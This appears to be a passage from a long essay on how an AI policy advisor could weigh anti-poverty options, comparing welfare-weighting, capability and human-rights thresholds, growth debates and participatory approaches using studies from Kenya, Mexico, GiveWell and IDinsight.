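Even with ε at 4, where a dollar for someone on $500 counts about ten times as much as a dollar for someone on $900, the planner would leave out a third of the poorest half. The main analysis used another formula, in which the weights depend on the dollar gap between people. Under it, the planner picked 91% of the poorest half only when a dollar at $500 counted about 20 times as much as one at $900, and 96% when it counted about 400 times as much. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing recipients by deprivation alone is unattractive "unless the planner's preferences are extremely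 redistributive". The 2022 version made the stronger claim that this approach was generally unattractive even for a highly redistributive planner.

This is good evidence that the neediest households are not always the ones that benefit most, but part of the gap arises because GiveDirectly gave every household the same sum. The households that gained most had about six members, while the poorest had about three. Dividing the average gains by the average household sizes gives roughly $80 per person in the poorest half and $67 in the other group. A planner who could vary the payment with family size would face a different and perhaps easier choice.

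The result also depends on which outcome is measured and how gains are forecast. On an index of food security, which covers problems such as skipped meals, the poorest half gained at least as much as the half predicted to gain most. A simple regression predicted that its "most impacted" half would gain $371 more than its poorest half, but the actual difference was $16. An advisor that relied on that regression would have passed over poor households for almost no extra benefit. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly, but the findings don't obviously favour the charity, because it selects people for their poverty.

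*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reports a similar pattern for other programmes. Targeting by benefit does better unless policymakers place extreme weight on helping people at high risk. However, this result holds only in simulations with better forecasts than real data often allow. A standard proxy means test ignores benefit and, as Sahoo and colleagues point out, has no obvious formal link to minimising any loss of welfare.

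### Weighing schooling, health and life against money

Programmes change more than consumption, and the other outcomes need weights too. In a trial with adolescent girls in Malawi, the economists Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler compared cash that depended on school attendance with unconditional cash. The conditional cash kept more girls in school, but the unconditional cash prevented more early marriages and pregnancies, plausibly because girls who left school kept receiving it.

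Neither arm of the trial did better on every outcome, so an advisor has to weigh the outcomes against each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the same money conditional cash keeps ten more girls in school and unconditional cash prevents four more early marriages. Unconditional cash is then better if preventing one early marriage is worth more than keeping 2.5 girls in school, and a bigger trial could not settle whether it is.

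GiveWell publishes exchange rates of this kind and calls them moral weights. GiveWell (2025) gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for one year and measures everything else against that:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
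| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |

Using doublings of consumption as the unit assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption (ε = 1). GiveWell very roughly estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Using GiveWell's weights, and 127 units for preventing the death of a child aged one to four, these outcomes are worth 15, 240 and 254 units respectively.

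Cash would catch up with malaria medicine only if a child's life counted for fewer than 7.5 doublings, and few people would set the value that low. Clubfoot treatment and malaria medicine differ by only 6%, which is surely less than the error in the estimates, so an advisor would have no good basis for ranking one above the other.

The figure for cash also leaves out any effect on health, which may be a serious omission. TIME (2026) describes a working paper from late 2025 in which infant mortality fell by 48% among households in rural Kenya that received GiveDirectly's cash. If $10,000 in cash prevented even a tenth of a child's death on average, that would add between 8 and 13 units to the 15. Cash would still be far behind malaria medicine, but up to nearly half of its value would come from an outcome that a consumption measure leaves out.

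With these weights, the advisor can compare Option 3 (clean water and child nutrition) with the cash options. If the payments last a year, Option 2 is worth 1.14 doublings of consumption and Option 1 is worth 0.68. Option 3 is worth more than either if it lowers one five-year-old's risk of dying that year by a little under one percentage point, or if it prevents illness that would take away half a year of healthy life. An impartial welfare maximiser would not choose Option 4. It would choose Option 2 if the water and food only make life more convenient, and Option 3 if they prevent enough death or illness.

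Some researchers want to replace this mixture of outcomes with a single unit, the wellbeing-year. One wellbeing-year is a one-point rise on a 0–10 life-satisfaction scale for one person for one year. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) uses the unit to recalculate two of GiveWell's main weights, for doubling consumption and for preventing the death of a young child. The calculation includes the effect of bereavement on the rest of the household, which GiveWell does not model separately.

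The choice of unit matters most for programmes that change how people feel without changing how much they consume. If therapy lifts someone's depression, her consumption may stay the same, so a consumption measure would show no gain, while her rating of her life might rise by a point or more. Supporters of wellbeing-years have argued on these grounds that therapy for depression does more good per dollar than cash transfers.

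In 2023, GiveWell used wellbeing-years to assess StrongMinds, a charity that provides therapy, and one of its own life-saving charities. It judged StrongMinds less cost-effective than the charities it already recommended. Whether therapy beats cash is a separate question, and in some ways an easier one. Comparing therapy with saving lives requires deciding what level of satisfaction is no better than being dead. Sixty more years at 5 out of 10 are worth 300 wellbeing-years if that level is 0, but only 180 if it is 2. Therapy and cash mostly change lives that will continue anyway, so the choice of level hardly affects the comparison between them. That comparison depends mainly on how large the effects are, how long they last and whether people in different situations use the scale in the same way.

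### The weights inside an existing programme

Most governments never publish weights, but their decisions imply some. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) infers these weights from Mexico's PROGRESA, a large programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month if they kept up school attendance and visits to the doctor. The programme gave each household a poverty score and paid those that ranked high enough.

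A programme might pay poor families before richer ones because it gives their welfare more weight or because they would gain more from the money. If both groups would gain equally, the ranking implies a higher welfare weight for the poor. If the poor would gain somewhat more, equal weights could explain the same ranking, and if they would gain much more, it would even be consistent with a higher weight for the rich. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much each group would gain.

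Björkegren and colleagues could estimate this because PROGRESA started in 320 randomly chosen villages before it reached another 186. They first predicted how much each kind of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance, then looked for the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households. Whenever one household ranks above another, its weight multiplied by its benefit should be at least as large as the other's, apart from random error. Thousands of such comparisons narrow down the possible weights.

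Indigenous households gained much more from the programme than otherwise similar households. They also ranked much higher, which could be mistaken for favouritism, but once the calculation accounted for their larger gains, the ranking implied a weight for them about 16% lower than for others. The ranking also implied extra weight for larger families and for households whose head had less schooling. A household with half the income of another got about 14% more weight. Because the calculation already counted consumption in logarithms, that 14% looks more like a prioritarian preference for the poor than a utilitarian one, although the two are hard to separate if the logarithmic curve is wrong.

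The ranking also implied that PROGRESA valued some outcomes differently from the families themselves. A government that trusted parents completely would value the freedom the money gave them, however they used it. Björkegren and colleagues firmly reject the idea that PROGRESA worked this way. In 2023, they surveyed 429 Mexican residents and found similar views about which households should come first and about overriding some of parents' choices.

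These weights would justify the ranking, but they may not be the ones officials had in mind. Officials may have been wrong about who would benefit, and in 1997 they had no trial to consult. The weights also depend on which characteristics the researchers include. If a programme discriminated by race and the analyst left race out, the bias might show up as a weight on income.

The method is probably more useful to an advisor before a programme starts than afterwards. Björkegren and colleagues show that a Mexican official who cared only about schooling should have put richer households first, while one who cared only about consumption should have put indigenous households first. An official who saw both rankings could object to the priorities before anyone lost a payment.

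### Objections

Many economists have doubted that anyone can compare one person's welfare with another's, since no instrument can measure both A's satisfaction and D's. We can estimate how quickly money loses value to one person from the gambles she accepts, but that only compares her own welfare at different amounts of money. In the Kenyan study, the planner picked 91% of the poorest half under a setting that describes someone who would take a certain $41 instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing, which seems ordinarily cautious. Applied across people, the same setting makes a poor person's dollar count 20 times as much as a slightly less poor person's, and choices about gambles don't show that this weighting is right.

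A defender can reply that most decisions don't need a precise comparison. If all of A's money becomes consumption, Option 2 beats Option 1 for every value of ε above zero. The ministry only has to accept that an extra cent matters more to a person the poorer she is, and that the same curve applies to everybody. Anyone who rejects this can't say that a dollar does more for a hungry child than for a millionaire, and few people would write a budget that way. Haushofer and colleagues also suggest that the formula may describe only what the planner cares about, in which case it requires no access to anyone's mind. The calculation still works on that reading, but it becomes a claim about the planner's values rather than about welfare. The objection still applies to people whom the common curve plainly doesn't fit, such as someone who has to spend half her income on medicine.

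Critics also say that experts' weights are political choices presented as technical ones, and they can point to GiveWell's history. Its weights used to come mainly from its staff's personal values, and staff turnover alone sometimes changed them substantially from one year to the next. In early 2019 they put a child's death at 48 and an adult's at 85. After a survey of poor people in Ghana and Kenya, GiveWell raised both to 100. It then asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued lives at different ages, and used the answers to arrive at the present figures. Malaria patients and health ministers had no vote on the weights, which help decide where hundreds of millions of dollars go. GiveWell says that if it doubled the value it places on consumption, some income programmes that it now turns down might qualify.

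GiveWell calls its weights unsatisfactory, admits that they lack a clear rationale, and offers a tool that lets donors substitute their own. IDinsight, the research organisation that ran the survey, suggests in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world, though GiveWell was its client. A better defence of GiveWell is that critics can contest weights they can see, as with UNDP's index. Nobody could contest PROGRESA's weights for a quarter of a century because they weren't written down. But publishing weights doesn't give the people who chose them the authority to do so.

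Another objection, from the economist Lant Pritchett, is that attention to individual projects distracts from economic growth. Whole countries have escaped poverty through growth, and he thinks well-evaluated programmes contribute little by comparison. A government's trade or industrial policy can determine whether the children of people who receive cash transfers will need them too, even though the effect of a transfer is easier to measure.

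Faster growth raises the welfare score, so this is not an objection to maximising it. If everyone in the four-person country consumed 10% more, the score with ε at 1 would rise by 0.381. That is less than half of what Option 2 achieves, but Option 2's gain lasts only as long as the payments. If the payments last a year and the gain from growth lasts twenty, a reform that costs the same and has a one in ten chance of success is about as good as the cash.

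The main dispute is over the one-in-ten chance of success. If the chance is one in a hundred, cash is ten times better, and researchers cannot settle the question by assigning trade policies to countries at random. It is clearly wrong to treat every growth reform as worthless, as an advisor that accepts only evidence from trials will do, but an advisor that accepts any plausible guess can justify almost any reform because the assumed benefits are so large. It would be more honest to show the minister how likely a reform must be to succeed before it beats cash, and let people who know the country's politics judge whether it is that likely.

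Projects and growth also overlap more than the argument implies. Haushofer and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that each dollar of the Kenyan transfers generated about $2.50 of local economic activity, some of it among households that received no transfer. But that estimate covers only the first few years after the payments, and Pritchett's claim is about growth that continues for decades.

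## The case for universal standards of capability, rights and justice

A welfare score ranks every outcome by a single principle. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, doubts that one principle is enough, and explains why with a story about three children who want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no toys. Carla made the flute herself, after months of work. Each child's claim is true, and the other two don't dispute it.

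Someone who wants the flute to bring as much enjoyment as possible will probably give it to Anne. Someone who wants to reduce inequality will choose Bob, and someone who thinks people are entitled to what they make will choose Carla. All three judges know the facts and are unbiased. Sen concludes that several principles of justice can survive careful, impartial argument and still conflict.

Ministries hear the same claims. In the Kenyan cash study, the households likely to gain most had Anne's claim and the most deprived had Bob's. A farmer whose land the government wants for a road has Carla's claim. The farmer's claim depends on how she came to own the land, which a score that only adds up consumption leaves out.

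People who disagree about the flute can still agree that no child should go hungry while there is food to spare. Under the second of the five answers, which builds on this kind of agreement, every person is owed certain things, such as enough food, basic schooling and protection from violence, and a government may not withhold them from some people to produce a higher total.

### What people are able to do

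Sen argues that income is a poor measure of how someone's life is going because people need different amounts of it to live equally well. He argues that satisfaction is also a poor measure because people who have been deprived for years may learn to want little (an adaptive preference).

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put Sen's account into mathematical form for people who design AI systems:

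b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is what a person has, c is her own characteristics, s is the society she lives in, and f is the way she uses what she has. The result, b, is her functionings, Sen's term for what she actually does and is, such as reading or being well nourished. Her capability is the whole set of functionings she could reach by choosing differently. For example, a two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but may not be for someone who has grown frail. If two people live on $3.10 a day and one uses a wheelchair in a town without ramps, neither is poor by the $3.00 line, but the wheelchair user can do much less with the money.

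A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. Supporters of the capability approach therefore want governments to secure people's ability to eat and leave the choice to them. Capability is harder to measure than consumption because surveys mostly record what people do, so analysts have to infer what else they could have done.

### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal to write one

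The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside Sen, lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (being able to plan one's own life); affiliation with others; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that a society is decent only if it secures a threshold level of all ten for everyone. A surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortfall in another, so a government that denies women the vote can't make up for it by building them better clinics.

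Sen refuses to write a fixed list of capabilities because he thinks the ones that matter depend on what the list is for. A school-meals programme and a new constitution, for example, need different lists. He also thinks each society should weigh capabilities through public debate, which a philosopher would cut short by settling the weights in advance.

Sen's reliance on public debate is harder for an AI policy advisor to follow than Nussbaum's list of capabilities. A ministry with a budget deadline can't wait for a national debate, and some governments would jail the people who started one. Nussbaum's list gives the advisor a starting point, and she presents it as open to revision. Sen's objection to a fixed list is still a good reason to let citizens change hers, which they can't do if a foreign developer has built it into the software.

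### Obligations in human rights law

Human rights lawyers take their list from treaties. The main one for poverty is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which more than 170 states have ratified. It creates several kinds of duty:

- **Minimum core obligations.** A state must secure at least a basic level of each right, including essential food, primary health care and basic schooling. If it says it can't afford this, it has to show that it gave these needs priority and used everything it had.
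- **Progressive realisation.** Beyond the core, a state may take time to fulfil the rights, but it must devote the maximum of its available resources to them and avoid moving backwards.
- **Non-discrimination.** This duty applies immediately. A poor country may build its schools gradually, but it may not build them only where the ruling ethnic group lives.

Olivier De Schutter, until recently the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty and human rights, adds a duty to let people in poverty take part in designing policy. In *The Roadmap for Eradicating Poverty Beyond Growth* (2026), he also argues that a rights approach changes the question from how much poverty there is to who is responsible for it. A welfare maximiser has no particular use for knowing who is responsible unless it helps to predict what will work.

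### Thresholds as limits on the search

In the welfare approach, an advisor looks for the affordable option with the highest score. With universal standards, it first discards every option that leaves someone below a threshold, and only then compares what remains. In symbols:

Choose the option with the highest W, subject to kᵢⱼ ≥ tⱼ for every person i and every capability j

Here kᵢⱼ is person i's level of capability j, and tⱼ is the threshold for that capability. The thresholds constrain the search and are not terms in the sum, so no gain elsewhere can outweigh a breach.

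London and Heidari defend this structure. They point out that a single utility function assumes both that every part of a person's life fits on one scale and that trading one part for another is not wrong in itself. But their model deals with how an AI system affects individual users, such as an older person with a virtual assistant, and they don't intend it for automated compliance checks. An advisor could use thresholds to flag a problem and leave the verdict to a person.

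Suppose someone in the four-person country proposes a dam. It would double what C and D live on, to $5.60 and $10.00 a day, but flood half of A's land and cut her consumption from $1.00 to $0.50 a day. With ε at 1, the welfare score rises by 0.693, which is more than Option 1 achieves, so a maximiser would build the dam. With ε at 2, the score falls and the maximiser would refuse, but only because so few people gain. If C and nine people like D all doubled their consumption, the maximiser would build the dam even with ε at 2.

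An advisor that treats A's subsistence as a constraint would reject the dam however many people gained, and look for a different version of the project. C and D gain $7.80 a day between them, and $0.50 of that would restore A's consumption. A welfare maximiser would also prefer the dam with this compensation, if it were an option. If nobody will pay the compensation, the maximiser would still build the dam, but the advisor with constraints would not.

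### When the budget is too small

None of the four options meets every threshold. Bringing A, B and C up to $3.00 would cost $3.20 a day, and the ministry has $1.20. An advisor that applied the constraints literally would reject all four, so it also needs a rule for choosing among options that fall short.

Most supporters of universal standards would lean towards Option 3, clean water and child nutrition for the households of A and B. It secures both for everybody in the country who lacks them, and both are near the centre of any minimum core. Extra cash can't buy clean water where there is no safe source, and hunger in early childhood can do damage that money doesn't repair later. Option 1 gives A nothing. Option 2 takes A to $2.20, still below the line. Option 4 spends most of its money on D while children go hungry, which is hard to reconcile with giving the core priority.

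The case for Option 3 depends partly on facts about A's village. If she could buy safe water and good food nearby, the cash in Option 2 might enable her household to get both and choose how to spend the rest. Someone who follows Sen in valuing freedom might then prefer the cash. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, because she thinks a government may insist on good nutrition itself for them, not just the opportunity for it.

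Different rules for assessing shortfalls can also give different answers. One rule counts how many shortfalls an option removes. A and B each fall short on consumption and on the five household deprivations (nutrition, water, cooking fuel, sanitation and flooring), and C falls short only on consumption, for a total of 13 shortfalls. If cash changes only consumption, Option 1 removes two, Option 3 removes four, and Options 2 and 4 remove none. But like the headcount, this rule favours people already near a threshold. A rule that starts with the person furthest behind would rule out Option 1, and applying it would then require some way to compare A's hunger with A's lack of money.

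Critics say that rights do not rank options when money is scarce, and this is largely correct. Suppose a ministry can either feed 100 children or send 300 to primary school. Both belong to the minimum core, and the covenant provides no way to weigh one against the other. De Schutter proposes 80 policy measures and warns that adopting a few in isolation may weaken their effect. He accepts that countries will have to phase them in, but a ministry that can afford only three gets little help in choosing them. It would need something like the welfare weights of the previous answer to choose among the options that the standards permit.

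Rights do give a ministry a reason to question its budget. The duty to use the maximum of available resources covers money the state could raise as well as money the finance minister has set aside. D lives on $2.00 more than the poverty line. If the ministry taxed away that $2.00 and added its own $1.20, it would have exactly the $3.20 it needs to bring everyone to $3.00. Few people would recommend taking 40% of D's consumption, and D might work less or leave. But an advisor that accepts the $1.20 as fixed has assumed that the state cannot reasonably tax D any further.

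### Whether global rules cause poverty

The philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks much of what keeps people poor lies outside any one country's budget. He argues that rich countries harm the poor by imposing global rules that foreseeably leave many people in severe poverty, when workable alternatives would leave fewer. If he is right, rich countries owe the poor more than charity, since even people who deny any duty to help strangers usually accept a duty not to harm them.

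Pogge objects to rules that let foreign companies and governments deal with whoever holds power in a country, even a general who has just seized it. Such a ruler can sell the country's oil, and the buyers become its legal owners. He can also borrow money that his citizens will still owe after he has gone. Pogge argues that these rules make coups more rewarding and help dictators pay for their armies. He also objects to patent rules that raise the price of medicines and to rich countries' barriers to poor countries' exports.

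De Schutter makes a related argument about debt and tax. Developing countries have public debts of $31 trillion, and in a third of them debt payments exceed spending on health or education. Lean (2026) reports in *The poverty of growth*, a sympathetic summary of the Roadmap, that companies avoided an estimated $1.7 trillion in tax worldwide between 2016 and 2021. These sums are large enough to matter, but they don't show how much of the money would reach poor people if the rules changed.

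Pogge's critics have attacked the argument at several points:

- Mathias Risse, a philosopher, asks what the harm is measured against. Compared with earlier centuries, people under the present global order are less likely to be poor and live longer. A defender of Pogge can answer that a slaveholder who feeds his slaves better each year is still harming them, so improvement over time is the wrong test. But the right test, a comparison with a better set of rules, requires knowing what those rules would achieve.
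- Others point out that some countries have escaped poverty under the same global rules that left others poor, and conclude that domestic institutions make the difference. Pogge replies that some pupils in a class do better than others, but a bad teacher can still hold back the whole class. This shows that the critics' conclusion doesn't follow, without showing how much the rules matter.
- The philosopher Joshua Cohen argues that nobody has good evidence for Pogge's strongest claim, that modest changes to global rules would end most severe poverty.

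Cohen's objection is the most serious, because Pogge's moral principle could be entirely sound and still be of little help in deciding what to change. The objection doesn't refute weaker claims, for example that a particular debt or tariff does serious harm.

Pogge's view implies that an advisor confined to domestic policy has already taken a side. Whether this criticism is fair depends on who the principal is. A small country's finance ministry can't rewrite trade law by next year, so an advisor can reasonably leave trade law off its list, provided it doesn't tell the minister that the country's poverty has only domestic causes. Even a small country can negotiate over its debts, and De Schutter wants indebted countries to do so together. The omission is much harder to defend when the principal is a rich country's government. That government could change its own tariffs, patents or bank secrecy,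 but an advisor that only compares aid projects would never mention these options.

### Growth and jobs, or rights without waiting for growth

In 2026 the World Bank and De Schutter published opposing accounts of how to end poverty. According to the World Bank, 243 million fewer people would be extremely poor today if poverty had kept falling at its 2000–13 pace. The Bank expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than now unless income per person grows faster. Cutting extreme poverty to 3% of the world's population by 2050 would take per-person growth of about 4% a year, twice the rate of the past 25 years, according to Báo Mới's *Thế giới có 1/10 số người sống với mức thu nhập dưới*, a Vietnamese news report on the Bank's findings.

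The World Bank emphasises work because labour is nearly all that poor households have to sell. Adults in these households are only 6 percentage points less likely to have work than other adults, but they earn much less. The Bank estimates that employing 75% of the working-age adults in poor households would cut extreme poverty by a fifth, mainly among people near the poverty line. Raising poor workers' pay towards that of comparable workers who aren't poor could cut it by nearly half, and the poorest would gain most. These simulations show how much the gaps matter, but they don't identify a policy that would close them.

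De Schutter denies that growth is a sufficient or reliable way to end poverty, and objects to governments treating it as a precondition for everything else. He would rely more on public job guarantees, universal basic services, taxes on wealth and debt relief. *Eradicating poverty beyond growth* (De Schutter, 2024) cites a correlation of only 0.34 between growth and employment since 2012, but this figure comes from OECD countries, most of them rich, so it is weak evidence about the nine economies where more than half of the world's extremely poor people live. The Roadmap includes better evidence from 16 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2010, where earnings from work did most to reduce moderate poverty, but social protection played a larger part in reducing extreme poverty.

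The four-person country shows why both sides are partly right. Its people live on a total of $10.80 a day, and they would need $12.00 for everyone to have $3.00. Without money from outside, redistribution can't end poverty there until the economy has grown by at least 11%. But if everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, A won't reach $3.00 until hers has tripled, which takes 28 years at 4% a year and about 55 years at 2%.

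De Schutter accepts that low-income countries may still need to produce more, so he and the World Bank disagree less about the poorest countries than the titles of their reports suggest. They also disagree less about the climate than they seem to. De Schutter's 2024 report cites a study of 36 OECD countries in which 11 cut emissions while their economies grew, but at those rates they would take an average of 223 years to cut emissions by 95%. The World Bank estimates that the growth needed to end extreme poverty would add less than 5% to global emissions. Together, these findings suggest that the climate is a better reason to limit growth in rich countries such as Germany than in poor ones such as Malawi.

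Economists don't know how much faster growth in a country like Nigeria would raise the earnings of its poorest workers, or how large a job guarantee the government of a low-income country could pay for without growth. Better data would help answer both questions.

Better data won't settle what counts as poverty. De Schutter includes the shame of a family that can't afford a decent funeral or a smartphone when its neighbours can. By that definition, growth can reduce hunger and still leave more people excluded, because it raises what society expects of everyone. The World Bank's count of people living below $3.00 a day leaves out this exclusion. An advisor may therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether growth reduces poverty in the same country, depending only on which definition it uses.

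The other moral disagreement concerns people who lose from growth. The Roadmap states that "No economic objective, including growth, can justify policies that entrench deprivation or exclusion." Suppose a government weakens labour protections to attract factories. How many jobs this creates and how far wages fall are factual questions. Whether the new jobs can justify making some of the poorest workers poorer is a moral question, the same one raised by the dam, and a minister should see the forecast separately from the moral judgement.

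### Whether the standards are parochial or too rigid

Critics of Nussbaum say her list of capabilities reflects a liberal and mostly Western ideal that puts individual freedom first. Her defenders reply that a capability is only an option, so a woman who wants to stay at home loses nothing by having the right to take a job. Her community may lose something if its way of life depends on women not having that right, but Nussbaum holds that the woman should have it anyway.

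The conflict is sharper when it is between two universal standards. Nussbaum's capabilities belong to individuals and include being able to hold property on equal terms with others. The Roadmap calls on states to protect Indigenous peoples' collective rights to their lands. If a woman wants to sell her share of a forest that her people hold in common, Nussbaum's standard gives her some support, but under the Roadmap the state should protect the common holding. Ratified treaties don't fully answer the charge of parochialism either, because some of the governments that ratified them never consulted their citizens.

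The charge is much weaker for survival, food, clean water and basic health, which appear on nearly every list and which few parents anywhere would call foreign. An advisor that serves many countries could treat these as fixed and leave the rest of the list to each country's public debate, which concedes a good deal to Sen's view that public debate should decide what goes on the list.

Another objection is that thresholds neglect people just above them. About 3.7 billion people live below a higher line of $8.30 a day, and the World Bank warns that a single shock could make most of them poor again. An advisor that checked only today's consumption against the $3.00 line would treat a family on $3.05 with no savings as safe. It could avoid this by counting security as a capability and estimating how likely each family is to fall below the $3.00 line next year.

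Giving people below a threshold absolute priority is harder to defend. Bringing one very ill person up to a health threshold might cost a district's whole budget, which could otherwise make thousands of people just above the threshold a little healthier. Few supporters would insist on spending it all on one patient. They might instead count a gain below the threshold as worth, say, ten times a gain above it, but then the threshold only sets how much weight each gain in welfare gets, and the advisor is again maximising a sum.

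A supporter who gives up absolute priority can still distinguish between failing to improve someone's situation and making it worse. The ministry may have to leave the ill person's treatment unfunded because it can't afford everything, but a limited budget doesn't excuse flooding A's land so that C and D can live better.

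## The case for following the people who live in poverty

Under the third of the five answers, the advisor should ask A, B and C what they want and recommend what they choose. By contrast, it could compute a welfare score, or check every option against a list of capabilities, without asking them.

Supporters of this view make two separate claims. The knowledge claim is that people in poverty understand their own circumstances better than outsiders do, so policies that follow their advice will work better. The authority claim is that people who will live with a decision have a right to make it.

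People who live in poverty can have the right to decide even when they lack relevant knowledge. Suppose a village wants its new well beside the school, but a geologist knows that the water there is salty. She should tell the villagers, and they will probably choose another site. But her expertise doesn't entitle her to decide whether the village should have a well or a clinic. Similarly, a patient who knows no medicine still has the right to refuse an operation.

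An advisor that accepts only the knowledge claim will treat poor people's answers as evidence, and will stop using those answers when it finds a better way to predict what works. If it accepts the authority claim, it has to respect their choice even when it predicts that another option would do them more good.

### What outsiders get wrong

To test how well its staff understood poor people, the World Bank (2015) asked them to predict what the poorest third of residents in Jakarta, Nairobi and Lima believed, then compared the predictions with the residents' answers. Bretton Woods Project's *WDR 2015 mind over matter* (2015) gives the number of staff as 1,850.

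The best-known result is about vaccines. Of the staff, 42% predicted that most poor people in Nairobi would agree that vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilisation, but only 11% of the poor people surveyed there agreed. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of staff and the second is a share of poor people. Most of the staff did not make this mistake, but a large minority of these development professionals badly misjudged the people they worked for.

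The gap was wider on the statement "What happens to me in the future mostly depends on me." According to Philanthropy Daily, staff predicted that about 20% of poor people would agree, but 80 to 90% did. Even if those figures are only roughly right, staff greatly underestimated how much control poor people thought they had. Staff in country offices did no better than those at headquarters, and neither did staff who worked directly on poverty. The survey covered only three capital cities, though, so it is weak evidence about rural areas.

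Outsiders can also misjudge what people value. In Lesotho, planners fenced off grassland for commercially minded farmers, who were supposed to raise more productive animals and sell the surplus. Within a year, people had cut the fence, stolen the gates and burned down the association manager's office. Local people valued owning cattle more than having cash, but the planners had treated cattle as goods to sell. A correct forecast of the farmers' incomes would not have revealed this mistake.

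Participatory poverty assessments try to avoid such mistakes by asking poor people open questions, often in groups. The largest was the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*. Its first volume drew on 81 earlier assessments, with over 40,000 people in 50 countries, and its second reported fieldwork from 1999 with over 20,000 people in 23 countries. People described illness, violence and isolation as well as a lack of money. The researchers studied particular communities in depth, so even these large numbers can't show what share of the world's poor people hold a given view.

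Open questions can, however, reveal policies that a ministry would never have listed. In Zambia, an assessment found that the timing of school fees strained households, which led to a proposal to move the due date. In Niger, poor people ranked education only seventh among their priorities because they thought that what children learned did little to get anyone out of poverty. Their ranking partly reflected what they expected from the schools they had, so an advisor shouldn't conclude that they didn't care about education. They might have ranked better schools much higher.

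### Letting people in poverty define it

In the assessments, researchers still usually interpreted the answers. ATD Fourth World's *The hidden dimensions of poverty* (2019), a joint project with the University of Oxford, also involved people in poverty in the analysis. It covered Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each national team had 9 to 15 members, 4 to 6 of whom had lived in poverty.

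The teams first held separate discussions with 665 people in poverty, 262 people who worked with them and 164 academics, so that the professionals couldn't dominate. Most groups met for two days. Each team then combined its groups' conclusions into one national list and took it back to some of the participants. The six teams arrived with about 70 dimensions of poverty between them, and 32 delegates spent a week finding what the lists had in common. After further revision, they had nine dimensions:

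- The core experience of poverty consists of disempowerment, suffering in body, mind and heart, and struggle and resistance.
- Relations with others bring institutional maltreatment, social maltreatment and unrecognised contributions.
- The privations are a lack of decent work, insufficient and insecure income, and material and social deprivation.

Nearly all ten indicators in UNDP's index fall under the last of these, material and social deprivation. An advisor that used the index would therefore score a clinic that treats poor patients with respect the same as one that humiliates them, unless the humiliation kept people away and their health suffered.

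The discussions also produced details that a ministry could act on. Men in Tanzania described paying a tax to take a goat to the local auction, then another tax to take it home if nobody bought it. An advisor dividing up an anti-poverty budget would probably never consider abolishing the second tax, because doing so isn't a spending programme.

The process has weaknesses as a guide to what poor people think. ATD Fourth World is a campaigning movement, and it did not draw a random sample. Because academics and practitioners helped to write the final list, it is hard to tell what people in poverty would have written alone. Some local priorities were also lost in the search for common ground. In rural Tanzania, participants listed lack of water and the oppression of women as separate dimensions of poverty, but the international report treats environment and identity as factors that modify poverty.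 An advisor working in rural Tanzania would do better to start from the Tanzanian list.

### Trading lives against money

None of this shows an advisor how poor people would trade one good against another. In 2019, IDinsight asked roughly 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana to compare saving lives with raising incomes. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the two main methods.

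In one survey, an interviewer described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. People said how much they would pay for the medicine, in instalments if they wished. On average, they offered $204 for a child under five. Dividing that by the reduction in risk, 0.005, puts the value of a child's life at about $40,800.

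In the other, people chose between a programme that would save more children's lives in their community and one that would give more families there $1,000 each. Interviewers kept raising the number of families. Eventually 54% switched to cash, while 8% chose cash every time and 38% always chose to save lives, even when the alternative was $10 million in transfers.

IDinsight converted the answers into GiveWell's unit, doublings of consumption:

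| | Preventing the death of a child under five | Preventing the death of someone older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights in August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice of programme | 318 | 167 |

Both methods gave lives much more weight than GiveWell had, and both gave the most weight to young children. But the weight for a child was more than twice as high under one method as under the other, so the survey is better evidence for the direction of the change than for any particular number.

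The willingness-to-pay figures are especially fragile. Only 34% of respondents could say which is the larger risk, 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000, which is worse than guessing. IDinsight excluded the respondents who failed a basic test of understanding, about 38% of the sample. In an earlier pilot, making the medicine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay. If that pattern holds, asking about the larger effect would have produced a value of life one-fifteenth as large.

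Some of the 38% who never switched programmes told interviewers that life is sacred and can't be compared with cash. They may have meant it, or they may not have wanted to look callous. If they meant it, they were rejecting any exchange rate between lives and cash, and treating survival much as a defender of universal standards treats a threshold. Most of their neighbours did accept a trade, which is closer to how a welfare maximiser reasons. Averaging the two groups' answers misrepresents the people who refused to trade.

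IDinsight says the survey pushed GiveWell to give more to health charities, especially those that save young children. GiveWell wrote at the time that the changes had no major effect on how it recommended dividing its 2019 funding. Both could be true, since new weights can affect later years' grants. In a later note, GiveWell said it did not believe the results were a true and credible set of preferences. Its 2020 formula gave 60% of the weight to donors' answers and 30% to a standard measure of years of life lost, which it used partly as a stand-in for the survey. Poor people's answers therefore influenced GiveWell's weights somewhat, but GiveWell decided how much they counted.

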